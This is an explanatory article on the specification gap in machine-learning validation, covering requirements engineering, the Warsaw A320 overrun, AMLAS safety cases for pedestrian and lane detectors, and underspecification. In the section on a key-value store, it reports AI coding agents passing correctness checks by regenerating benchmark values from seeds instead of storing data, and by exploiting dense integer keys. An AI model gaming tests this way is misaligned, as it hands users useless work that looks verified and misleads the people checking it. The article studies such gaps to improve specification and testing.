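# The specification gap in machine-learning validation: stating what a model must satisfy and making assumptions explicit

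## What a specification is and where the gap opens

In machine learning, the specification gap is the difference between what people need a model to do and what somebody has written down and checked. The gap includes the conditions that the check takes for granted. Developers accept a model because it scored well enough on a benchmark, because it passed a set of tests or, less often, because someone proved a mathematical property of it. People usually want to know that the model will do its job, but this evidence supports a narrower claim. A benchmark score applies to data like the benchmark's, and a proof applies to the property and idealised system it specifies. A model can therefore pass every check correctly and still fail in use because of a condition that nobody stated.

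The vocabulary for describing such failures predates modern machine learning and comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with working out what a system is for. The computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed much of it together in the 1990s.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) separates the machine (the hardware and software that developers build) from the environment (the part of the world where people will feel the machine's effects). A requirement (R) is an effect in the world that the system must bring about or prevent. It concerns only the environment, which Zave later called the only thing that matters for requirements. A specification (S) states, in checkable form, what the system must do with its inputs and outputs. Environment assumptions (A)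 are what must be true of the environment for a system that meets S to fulfil R. The University of Waterloo's course glossary, *Terminology*, sorts the three by grammatical mood, with R and S expressing wishes and A stating facts, or what the developers take for facts.

Jackson and Zave's example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo, with a coin slot, a rotating barrier and a lock that a small computer controls. The zoo requires that the number of visitors who have entered, m, never exceed the number of coins inserted, n (m ≤ n). The computer cannot enforce this requirement directly. It receives a signal when a coin drops and when somebody pushes the barrier, but not when a visitor walks in. It can only lock and unlock the barrier, so it cannot make anyone pay.

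Jackson and Zave use facts about the turnstile to turn the requirement into something a programmer can implement. Pushes and entries alternate, beginning with a push, and nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. Entries therefore can never exceed pushes, so the program only has to keep pushes from exceeding coins. It can do this by locking the barrier in time to prevent another push whenever the two counts are equal. That instruction mentions only coins, pushes and lock signals, so it can serve as a specification. It protects the zoo's income only as long as the facts about the turnstile hold. If a child climbs over the barrier, the zoo loses a fee even though the program meets its specification.

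The zoo also requires that anyone who has paid can enter, but no program can guarantee that, since a queue or a police cordon might block the way. Jackson and Zave weaken the requirement to one the machine can meet, which is that the machine itself will not prevent entry. They also limit their claim about the lock to the case where lock and unlock signals alternate, because they do not know what the mechanism does otherwise.

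### Why a correct program can still fail

Write P for the program. A development succeeds when two conditions hold:

P ⊨ S

S ∧ A ⊨ R

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) summarizes Zave and Jackson's framework as two conditions: the program satisfies the specification, and the specification together with the environment assumptions implies the requirement. The notation most often quoted from Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper, reproduced in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), is K, S ⊢ R, where K stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) notes that the same paper also requires the specification to be consistent with what developers know about the environment. Without this condition, a specification that contradicted K would imply any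 requirement.

A proof that P ⊨ S gives no information about whether S ∧ A ⊨ R holds or whether A is true, because neither the assumptions A nor the requirement R appears in P ⊨ S. The proof would still be valid if someone replaced the requirement with its opposite or moved the system to a place where every assumption is false.

An aircraft accident shows the difference. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, overran the runway and came to rest beyond an earth bank. Two people died, as Ladkin records in a study of the aircraft's braking documentation. According to a textbook extract, O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, the computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds after landing, and the inquiry found that the braking software had operated according to its specification. Kang's university course slides, *Requirements and Risks*, summarise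 the case as a requirement, a specification and an assumption. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft after landing, should be available if and only if the aircraft is on the ground. The specification made it available if and only if the wheels were turning. The assumption was that wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is on the ground. On a wet runway they did not turn, so the software blocked the pilot's command, as its specification required. The slides simplify the real logic, but a proof that the software met its specification would still have held that day.

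Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation is checking that it does what people need in actual use. Authors draw the line between the two differently. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) also counts as verification the check that the specification S and the assumptions A together satisfy the requirements R. It keeps validation for asking whether developers have found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the environment. Its example is a door that opens for a valid password, on the assumption that people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That assumption may hold in an office. In a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the same software still meets its specification but lets the wrong people in.

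Machine-learning authors often use "validation" much more narrowly, to mean testing a model on part of a dataset that was set aside before training. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) describes splitting an existing dataset in this way as the standard method of testing a deep-learning system from the outside. The test can show that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not what is missing from the whole dataset. If nobody took photographs at night, for example, the held-out part has no night photographs either.

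### Names for the gap

In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), Poddey, Brade and colleagues, engineers working on automated driving at Bosch, describe any validation task as a triangle of purpose, context and realisation. For example, a technical system (the realisation) has to drive itself on a motorway (the purpose) in Germany by daylight (the context). Nobody can describe one of the three completely without the other two. Metal structures beside the road matter a great deal if the car relies on radar, while heat radiation may not matter until someone adds a sensor that responds to it.

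Poddey and colleagues distinguish the aimed purpose, which is what people implicitly expect, from the intended purpose, which is what they have explicitly stated. These terms follow the car industry's safety standards, although in ordinary English people intend what they aim at. Each step of development, from an idea to a sentence, then to a formal requirement and then to code, replaces one description with another, and the replacement is faithful only under certain assumptions. Poddey and colleagues call the resulting mismatch a deductive gap. Their specification gap is the deductive gap between the effect of a concrete specification and the solution that people implicitly aimed at. The broader sense given at the start of this section also includes the conditions that tests and proofs rely on.

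Poddey and colleagues observe that later refinement cannot restore something an earlier step left out, so developers have to go back to that step. They also observe that engineers usually derive their tests from the same simplified picture of the world that they used for the design. A mistaken assumption in that picture then affects both the design and the test, and the test passes. They call this a misleading argument and consider it worse than missing evidence, since it appears to confirm something false.

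Simon Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the functions people intend a system to have and the functions written in its specification.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem differently. It discusses AI coding agents, which revise a program repeatedly until an evaluator, such as a test suite, accepts it. Its "requirements" are the recorded constraints, roughly S, and its "stakeholder intent" is R. Its "model" is a model of the environment, meaning the operating conditions that developers assume or reproduce in tests, so it corresponds to A and is not a machine-learning model.

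| Gap | Definition | Place in the two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | The recorded requirements omit, distort or conflict with what stakeholders want | S leaves out something that R needs |
| Model gap | The assumed environment omits or misrepresents conditions in the real one | A is false or incomplete |
| Evaluation gap | The evaluator accepts a program that breaks the recorded requirements somewhere inside the assumed environment | P does not satisfy S, although it passed |

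A sound proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every case that the assumed environment admits, whereas a test suite covers only a sample. It does not close the other two gaps, because it takes S and A as given. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that those two are closed. One of their examples of a model gap is a proof that data survive a crash, which assumes storage behaviour that the actual device does not provide. Another is a test that replaces an outside service with a stand-in that ignores the service's rate limits.

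The terminology is not yet settled. Sion and April use "evaluation gap" only for a measurable quantity, the share of programs that pass the tests the builder can see minus the share that pass hidden tests of the same specification. They call the mismatch between program and specification a conformance gap. Their experiment also shows that tests can be too weak even when the code is correct. The agents' programs for three small services were correct, but when the experimenters planted 46 faults, the builder's own tests caught fewer than tests from a verifier that lacked the builder's working context.

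### A store that stored nothing

A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key and later uses the key to retrieve it. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write such stores from scratch, each to fit a written description of the required behaviour, the hardware and the expected traffic. The correctness check required each read to return exactly the bytes last written under that key.

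On one workload from YCSB, a standard benchmark for these systems, the agents made no progress for about twelve rounds and then reported a roughly sixfold increase in throughput. The new program passed the correctness checks. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, opened the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handles reads.

The benchmark uses synthetic data, computing each value from the key and a small seed, a number that starts the generator. The program had stopped storing values. It kept a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read, which let it fit the whole workload in memory. One of the published example descriptions illustrates the saving, though Liu and colleagues do not tie the incident to it. It has 250 million keys with 100-byte values, or 25 GB of data, and a memory budget of 8 GB. Seeds for those keys would take up 4 GB.

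The program is useless to any real client, because real data such as photographs and bank balances does not come from the benchmark's generator. Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom also built the system, find two gaps here. The requirement gap is that nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever values clients supply. This seemed too obvious to state, and they admit that it had not occurred to them. The model gap is that the assumed environment contained only predictable values. The evaluation gap played no part. Without storing anything, the program returned the right bytes for the values the benchmark generated, so a machine-checked proof confined to such values could have certified it too.

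Krentsel and colleagues maintain that the two gaps need separate repairs, since a more realistic workload would not add the missing requirement. This is only partly convincing here. The byte comparison already checked for the last value written, and no program can return arbitrary bytes that it has not kept in some form, so unpredictable values in the benchmark would have ruled out the trick without any addition to the specification. A separate requirement is useful where comparing bytes is not enough, for instance on whether values survive a restart. Liu and colleagues recommend both kinds of repair: hidden randomness in the values, and tests that restart the store or put its memory under pressure.

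In a simpler incident from the same project, the researchers asked for a store with an "8 GB memory budget". The first workable program took up 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within the first 30 seconds of the test, because the agent had given the entire budget to an index and left nothing for handling requests. Whoever wrote the description had assumed that any reasonable design would leave room. After the researchers added an explicit field for headroom, the same agent left about 15 per cent free. The original phrase was neither ambiguous nor vague, so tightening it would not have supplied the missing requirement. *HiddenLens* (2026) reserves the term "hidden assumption" for cases like this, where the proposition is absent from the text.

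### Learning from examples

Developers of hand-written software can at least try to write the specification S first and then program to it. Devanbu and colleagues observe that people use deep learning when specifying the target function is effectively impossible. A full rule for recognising a pedestrian in an image, for example, would have to cover distance, orientation, partly hidden bodies and all the natural variety of human shape and pose. They add that industry teams that turn to deep learning often have no formal requirements, only a general goal and a threshold on a performance measure.

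The examples and the threshold then serve as the specification S. P ⊨ S means only that the model gives the right answer on a certain fraction of a certain sample, and many different functions can satisfy this. Training searches among them for one that scores well, much as the coding agent searched for a fast store, without access to expectations that the examples don't express. One result is underspecification, where a training pipeline can return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour in use. To tell such models apart, developers need a stress test, which checks one stated requirement beyond accuracy on held-out data.

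Partial specifications are still possible. One can treat a model as a function N from inputs to outputs and write down a set of permitted input-output pairs, for example by capping the steering angle that a driving network may command. A common property of this kind is robustness, which requires that a small change r to an input i not change the output: N(i + r) = N(i) for every r up to some size ε. Devanbu and colleagues point out that for a classifier this cannot hold everywhere. A chain of small steps connects any input to any other, so if no step changed the output, the model would give the same output for every input. People therefore check robustness only around a limited set of chosen inputs, and the choice of inputs is part of the claim.

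Even when the learned component has a good specification, the system still depends on the assumptions, A. Kang's slides illustrate this with a lane-keeping assistant. R is that the car must not veer out of its lane. S is that the detector accurately identifies lane markings in the image and the controller issues correct steering commands. A is that the sensors report accurately, the driver responds to warnings and the steering wheel works. The word "accurately" in S again stands for a function that no one can write down, and improving the detector will not make a driver respond. Assumptions may also stop being true. Kang lists changes in the environment over time, adversaries who tamper with stop signs, and feedback loops such as predictive policing, where the system changes what it is trying to predict. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies Zave and Jackson's condition to machine-learning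 systems because a specification may look correct while the assumptions behind it are incomplete, unrealistic or out of date.

A test harness adds its own assumptions. It is the software around the model being tested, including the prompts, tools, settings, execution environment and scoring. Krentsel and colleagues treat how an evaluator observes and judges a program as part of the assumed environment, so a mismatch between the harness and actual use is a model gap in their sense.

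### Envelopes

Aircraft designers record limits of this kind in a flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which they have shown that an aircraft can fly safely. Outside the envelope, the aircraft may stall, break up or fly normally, but its designers haven't shown that it can fly there safely. By extension, an envelope for a machine-learning model is a written statement of the limits (inputs, conditions, uses, outputs) within which its developers mean a claim about the model to hold.

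The operational design domain, a term used in automated driving, is one kind of envelope. It sets out the conditions under which a system or a learned component should work. Poddey and colleagues give the example of German motorways by day. Other envelopes limit who may use a model, which decisions people may use it for, or which of its outputs they may act on.

Stating an assumption in the specification can change whether a piece of code is acceptable. In another of Liu and colleagues' runs, on a record of real cache traffic from Meta, the agent raised throughput sharply by dropping hashing, the usual method of assigning keys to places in memory, and using the key itself as the address. This worked because the keys were whole numbers with few gaps. With text or widely scattered numbers as keys, entries would collide and the store would silently return wrong data. Liu and colleagues treat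 the shortcut as a cheat if the store has to handle keys of any kind, and recommend scrambling the keys in testing to expose it. If the deployment will have only dense whole numbers, they would add that to the written description of the workload and treat the same code as a legitimate specialisation.

A written limit protects a system only if someone notices when operation crosses it. A runtime monitor checks during operation that the system is still inside its envelope. For the key-value store, Krentsel and colleagues suggest a monitor that compares the values returned with the values clients wrote. An assurance case combines such pieces into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It also records the assumptions where a reviewer can find and dispute them. Poddey and colleagues want developers to state every assumption, support each with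 evidence and keep monitoring them after release. They also want the monitors to be independent of the picture of the world that guided the design, so that they do not share its blind spots. If reality departs from that picture in a harmful way and no monitor covers the departure, nobody will notice until the loss occurs.

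## Writing the requirements for a pedestrian detector

A self-driving car must not hit people. In Jackson and Zave's terms this is a requirement, since it concerns only the road and the people on it, but engineers cannot test a neural network against it directly. To train the network, they need a statement about images. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for getting from the requirement to such a statement. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers writing the requirements will probably find unstated assumptions. Under the guidance, they should record each one, either in the description of the environment or as a further requirement.

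*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works through the case of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing in a British town.

### From the hazard to the detector

The hazard is that the car fails to stop for someone on the crossing. The vehicle-level requirement is that the car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, which would apply equally to a car without machine learning. This is narrower than a requirement not to hit people. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that people cross only at the crossing, and they set aside the opposite hazard of stopping for no reason. They define the operational design domain as UK roads in daylight and variable weather. Outside that domain, the car must switch to a fail-safe mode or hand control to a person, and the safety case for the whole vehicle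 must show that it does so safely.

The next step is to decide which part of the system's requirements the detector must meet. *The missing link* (2022) finds that arguments tend to stop at this step. Safety cases for automated driving state requirements for the whole system, proposals for learned components cover only the component, and nothing connects the two. Gauerhof and colleagues connect them through the car's design. A camera takes 30 images a second, the detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and later components decide whether to brake. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct positions.

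"Close" means within one metre. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that everyone within that distance intends to cross, which errs on the side of stopping. They also assume, less cautiously, that nobody further away will cross before the car arrives. A car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to travel 50 metres, and in that time a person walking at 1.5 metres per second goes 4.5 metres. The car may still react to such a person later, but the requirement does not cover them.

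Gauerhof and colleagues derive the 50 metres by assuming that the car travels at 60 km/h at most and that comfortable braking on a damp road slows it by about 20 km/h each second. They conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop. However, a car that slows evenly from 60 km/h to rest in three seconds averages 30 km/h and covers only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would allow 1.5 seconds at full speed for recognising the pedestrian and starting to brake, which is a sensible reserve, but Gauerhof and colleagues do not state what the extra distance is for.

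*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a fuller account for a system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while they taxi. The aircraft moves at up to 15.43 metres per second, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second, and the camera must detect the sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and about 20 while braking. That leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the detector to confirm the sign, which Pai's detector does over 12 successive images.

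Gauerhof and colleagues also require the detector to place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position, a margin they judge sufficient without giving a calculation. If the person labelling a training image draws a box that leaves out an arm or a leg, a detector can match the label and still be more than 50 cm off. Each box must therefore contain the whole pedestrian. It must also be no more than 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that does, because very large boxes would mark empty road as occupied.

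### Errors in successive frames

A detector sees the same person many times, so a requirement must also specify how often it may miss that person. Two later examples use the same steps with different numbers. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on AMLAS, uses stop signs instead of pedestrians.

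| | Gauerhof and colleagues: crossing | *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*: emergency braking | Paterson and colleagues: stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 50 m | 80 m | 80 m |
| Detections | At most 1 miss in 5 frames | 93% accuracy; at most 1 miss in 5 frames, in 99% of sequences | 95% of frames |
| Position error | 50 cm | 50 cm | 1.2 m |
| False detections | Left out | At most 0.1% per image | Under 1% per frame |

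Paterson and colleagues start from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, which developers might set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car will meet, then use the frame rate and the logic of the decision component to work out how many frames must contain a detection. They do not give values for these, so a reader cannot recompute the 95 per cent.

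The figure also depends on how errors in neighbouring frames are related. Suppose each sign appears in 20 frames and the detector misses 5 per cent of all frames. The detector meets the requirement whether it misses every sign in just one frame or misses one sign in twenty in all 20 frames. Gauerhof and colleagues allow one miss in five because they assume the next component ignores changes that last a single frame, which only helps if misses are isolated.

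In SMIRK's tests, misses were not independent of each other. The complete system missed 193 pedestrians within 80 metres on the developers' own test images, or about 0.2 per cent. If the misses had been independent, two or more would have fallen in the same five frames in less than 0.004 per cent of cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports 0.24 per cent, more than 60 times as high. The system still passed because its miss rate was so low.

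SMIRK did worse on a second set of images kept for independent verification, with two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of the five-frame windows. The written requirement allows 1 per cent, but the table of test results uses a limit of 3 per cent, and the paper reports the requirement as satisfied. Much of the increase in misses came from a second network, a safeguard that rejects images unlike the training data so that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones. Within 80 metres, this network cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

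Small changes of wording also matter. Paterson and colleagues require the probability of a false stop sign to be less than 1 per cent in each frame. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies a newer automotive standard to the same example, but writes that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. Hawkins surely means the same thing, but the sentence literally permits false signs in 99 frames out of 100. Even with the clearer wording, a 1 per cent rate at 30 frames a second produces a false sign about every three seconds, which a later component has to discard.

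Paterson and colleagues then combine the requirements for detection, false alarms and position into one that developers can compute, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score depends on the share of signs found, the share of detections that are correct and the overlap between predicted and true boxes. Good results on one can offset poor results on another, and the AMLAS guidance itself warns against relying too heavily on a single measure. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers would have to show that reaching 0.90 ensures all three original requirements are met.

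### Pedestrians the requirements leave out

Performance requirements cover expected conditions, and robustness requirements cover variation in them. One example in the AMLAS guidance is that the component shall identify a person irrespective of their pose. SMIRK's developers narrowed this to upright poses, which excludes somebody who has fallen in the road. The specification also assumes a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The simulator supplied eight human figures, one of them a child. SMIRK's 93 per cent accuracy figure also began as an example in the guidance, although the developers say they checked it in their own tests.

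Written requirements expose gaps in data. Gauerhof and colleagues compared their requirements with JAAD, a public set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. They found no British Pelican crossings, people with disabilities, umbrellas or fog in it, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. They concluded that JAAD was not sufficient for their purpose. A detector they trained on it missed, on average, 8 per cent of unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47 per cent of unobstructed pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall. The average miss rate for pedestrians of the smaller size rose to 62 per cent when more than three quarters of the body was hidden. They had no way to test the rule of one miss in five frames.

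Occlusion, where something hides part of a person, is hard to specify. SMIRK's detector found 99.9 per cent of pedestrians in the developers' test images but only 78 per cent of the occluded ones. These made up less than 1 per cent of the images, so missing them barely lowers the overall figure. It also matters which part of the body is hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), hiding joints of the lower body, as a parked car can, produced an average gap of 21.1 per cent in miss rates, against 4.7 per cent for the head. A requirement that specifies only "50 per cent occlusion" does not distinguish between these cases.

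Paterson and colleagues define variation by listing levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Even this short list yields 1,728 combinations, and they expect developers to justify leaving anything out. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, turns such conditions into test slices that a program can select, using average brightness to identify night scenes and the number of detected people to identify dense crowds. If the count comes from the detector under test, the crowd slice will omit any crowd it misses. Slices also need weights. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing somebody directly in front of the car is worse than missing somebody in a distant crowd, a difference an ordinary miss rate does not capture.

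Even a detector that meets its specification cannot guarantee the vehicle-level result. SMIRK braked at the first possible frame in all 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, and it still hit two of them. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed the car. The detector is supposed to act when a collision is less than four seconds away, which gives enough time only if the pedestrian is in view that early. In the notation of the previous section, the detector satisfied S, but R failed because A did not hold.

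### The semantic gap

People's intentions for a system are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than any concrete specification. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces the semantic gap between intended and specified functions to three causes.

The first is the complexity and unpredictability of the surroundings. City streets contain people and vehicles of many different shapes and speeds, and they change as new kinds of transport appear and pedestrians adapt their behaviour to automated cars. A list of crossing types or clothing will therefore eventually go out of date.

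The second cause is the complexity of the system. A car needs several kinds of sensor to make up for the weaknesses of each, and software to reconcile their outputs. Machine learning can learn functions that nobody can write down, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty from specifying the behaviour to showing that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In their example, a network gives an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian in one frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26 per cent for a pedestrian and 67 per cent for a road sign.

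The third is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. A driver who supervises the car can handle cases the specification omits. SMIRK's developers relied on this when they rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. Without a driver, the specification has to define what the car does in every situation, including those with no completely safe option. Some of these choices used to require ethical or legal judgement.

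Developers can narrow the specification gap by addressing its causes. They can confine the car to mapped districts or certain stretches of motorway, restrict learned components to well-defined tasks and add independent sensors. Burton and colleagues point out that confining the car makes it less useful and adding sensors makes it more expensive.

### Assurance cases and contracts

An AMLAS safety case records these assumptions in a diagram that uses a standard notation, Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim has its own box and is supported by narrower claims and finally by evidence such as test results. Other boxes attached to a claim give its context, its assumptions and the justification for how the author split it into narrower claims. Paterson and colleagues stress that the argument holds only where its contexts hold.

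The top claim in the pattern is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. The pattern also states the assumption that the wider safety process identified those requirements correctly. If 50 metres is the wrong distance, every claim below the top one can still be true. The AMLAS guidance leaves this assumption to the safety case for the whole vehicle, which must support it with separate argument and evidence.

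A contract expresses the same dependence in a form that a computer can check. It pairs assumptions about a component's surroundings with guarantees that the component meets when those assumptions hold. For the crossing, the detector's contract might assume daylight and a clean lens and guarantee positions accurate to within 50 cm. The braking controller's contract would assume that accuracy and guarantee a stop. The two contracts are compatible if the detector's guarantee is at least as strong as the controller's assumption. If the controller needed positions within 30 cm instead, checking the contracts would reveal the mismatch before anyone built the car.

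A trained network comes with no error specification, unlike ordinary software, which often has guarantees that engineers can write into a contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a controller that keeps a vehicle safe when perception is perfect, and describes a method for correcting a real detector's output so that the vehicle stays safe. The method uses a perception contract, which bounds the detector's error. Rain and fog can increase that error, so a bound that engineers obtained in clear weather depends on an assumption about the weather.

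### From failures per hour to errors per frame

The most explicit derivation concerns lane markings. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, including Burton, 2025) uses the example of a car that keeps itself centred in a motorway lane at 31 metres per second. The car must stay within its safe area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Perception may account for a little under half of that probability. Its error in the car's sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames.

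To turn this into an error rate per frame, Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of a failure lasting all 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each frame had an independent error probability p, the condition would be p¹⁴³ < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and p could be as high as 0.86, so a detector that is wrong in six frames out of seven would pass. They reject the independence assumption because neighbouring images resemble each other, so an error in one makes an error in the next more likely. They apply a growth factor of 1.05 per frame and obtain p < 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973.

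They leave the full derivation to later work, but the following product reproduces their figure:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

On this reading the factors exceed 1 after 75 frames, which is impossible for probabilities. Capping them at 1 raises the permitted error rate to about 24 per cent. The permitted rate is 86, 24 or 2.7 per cent, depending on an assumption about successive frames for which the case study includes no measurements. Another requirement limits how long the detector may report no lane, and its bound of 0.798 per frame over 94 frames is the value that follows if frames are independent, so the two requirements seem to rest on different assumptions about successive frames.

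Shahbeigi and colleagues derived a required accuracy of 0.973 but finally require only 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. They say they balanced the derived value against other safeguards in the car and the results of offline validation, but they do not show how. They also require recall (the share of real markings found) above 0.910 and precision (the share of detections that are real) above 0.995. For position, they limit the mean squared error to 0.66 metres. The unit should be square metres, and a mean below the limit still allows individual errors well above it.

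These faults are visible because the case study sets out its chain of requirements. It also handles two matters better than the earlier examples. Some failures are systematic, which means a particular input always triggers them, and no probability describes them usefully. If testers can reproduce a failure found during validation, Shahbeigi and colleagues treat the earlier assumptions as void and repeat the safety process. They also attach each requirement to a partial operational domain, such as a motorway in sunshine, and add further domains, such as the same motorway in rain, until the domains cover all the conditions that affect the detector. They label the conditions they judge irrelevant and keep them on record.

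### Causal models and repeated assurance

Lists of conditions do not show how one condition affects another. Rain lengthens the braking distance and also blurs the image, so the detector must recognise pedestrians from further away using poorer images. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes a formal model of the circumstances in which a system can operate safely, covering the environment, the context and the system's own state. The model combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causal links in a form that people can read and machines can verify. Engineers could use it to trace a hazard to its causes and to refine a safety constraint when the context changes. Monitors could also use it during operation to compensate for remaining weaknesses in the learned component.

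Such a model is another written description of the world, and it can also be incomplete. In an article on world models, the University of York asks how anyone can know that a model is adequate for safety assurance. Part of the answer is to keep revising the model. In Hawkins's approach, developers report each known weakness of the learned component, and the conditions that trigger it, to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team can then add safeguards or change the requirements.

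### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Critics of assurance cases object that the format encourages confirmation bias. The writer starts with the claim that the system is safe and looks for evidence to support it, and a tidy diagram can make a weak argument look complete. SMIRK lends some weight to this objection. The people who inspected its requirements came from the organisations that wrote the paper, and three of the authors decided that two of the final tests had passed. A limit of 1 per cent also became 3 per cent by the time the results were reported, which could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith.

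People who believe in their system will do so with or without a safety case, but a written argument gives others a chance to prove them wrong. Gauerhof and colleagues used their own requirements to reject their own data. Readers can find the 25 metres missing from the group's braking distance, or the change of limit in SMIRK's tests, only because the numbers were published. This scrutiny depends on having readers who want to find faults. The evidence must also include tests that could expose the system's failures. SMIRK's tests stepped through a fixed grid of scenarios, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* recommends adding search programs that look for scenarios in which the car fails.

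## Models with equal test scores that behave differently in use

The pedestrian detectors of the previous section had written requirements for distance, position and missed frames. Developers of most learned models set only one requirement, a good score on held-out data, and many different models can meet it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how far such models can differ. They trained the same systems repeatedly, changing only details that leave the test score almost unchanged, and then examined behaviour that the score does not measure. The work first appeared as a preprint in November 2020, and its image and language models are now several generations out of date, but researchers still use its vocabulary and method.

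### Definition

D'Amour and colleagues call the full procedure for training and validating a model a pipeline. To state formally what makes a pipeline underspecified, let T be the distribution that supplies both training and test examples, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss, or penalty, when a model f answers f(x) and the right answer is y. The expected loss of f is

L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from T

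and the models that pass validation form the set

F* = { f : L(f) ≤ L_min + ε }

where L_min is the lowest expected loss the pipeline can reach and ε is a difference too small to matter. A held-out test can show that a model belongs to F*, but it gives no reason to prefer one member to another. In Jackson and Zave's terms, membership of F* is the specification S. If some members fulfil the requirement R and others don't, under the same assumptions A, then S ∧ A ⊨ R is false.

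Underspecification is a different fault from a mismatch between the training data and the place of use. Suppose every pedestrian in the training photographs stands on a striped crossing, and stripes are easier to recognise than people. The detectors with the best scores will respond to stripes, and all of them will fail on a plain road. Now suppose stripes and body shape predict the label equally well. Some training runs may then produce a detector that responds to stripes and others one that responds to body shape, with the same score. The detectors already differ before they are tested on a plain road, where the difference shows. Retraining the model several times helps to tell the two faults apart. If every retrained model fails in the same way, the data are the more likely cause, and if only some fail, the pipeline is underspecified.

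Related literatures use different names for such disagreement between models. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) lists predictive multiplicity, the Rashomon effect and, in industry, churn. Churn is the disruption that follows when a new model changes individual predictions without improving accuracy.

### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the definition with a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. (In this example only, S is a number of people.) Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β per day and recover at a rate γ per day, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days. The number of infected people changes by

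dI/dt = β(S/N)I − γI

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to

dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I, which gives I(t) ≈ I(0)e^((β − γ)t)

Early case numbers therefore show the difference between the two rates but give almost no information about either rate alone. The pairs (β, γ) = (0.30, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.20) both give growth of 0.20 per day, so cases double about every three and a half days, and ten cases become about 164 in two weeks. The reproduction number, β/γ, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a fully susceptible population. It is 3 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

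| | β = 0.30, γ = 0.10 | β = 0.40, γ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth per day | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Infectious period | 10 days | 5 days |
| Reproduction number | 3 | 2 |
| Share infected at the peak | 30% | 15% |
| Share ever infected | 94% | 80% |
| Early growth if contacts halve | 0.05 | 0 |

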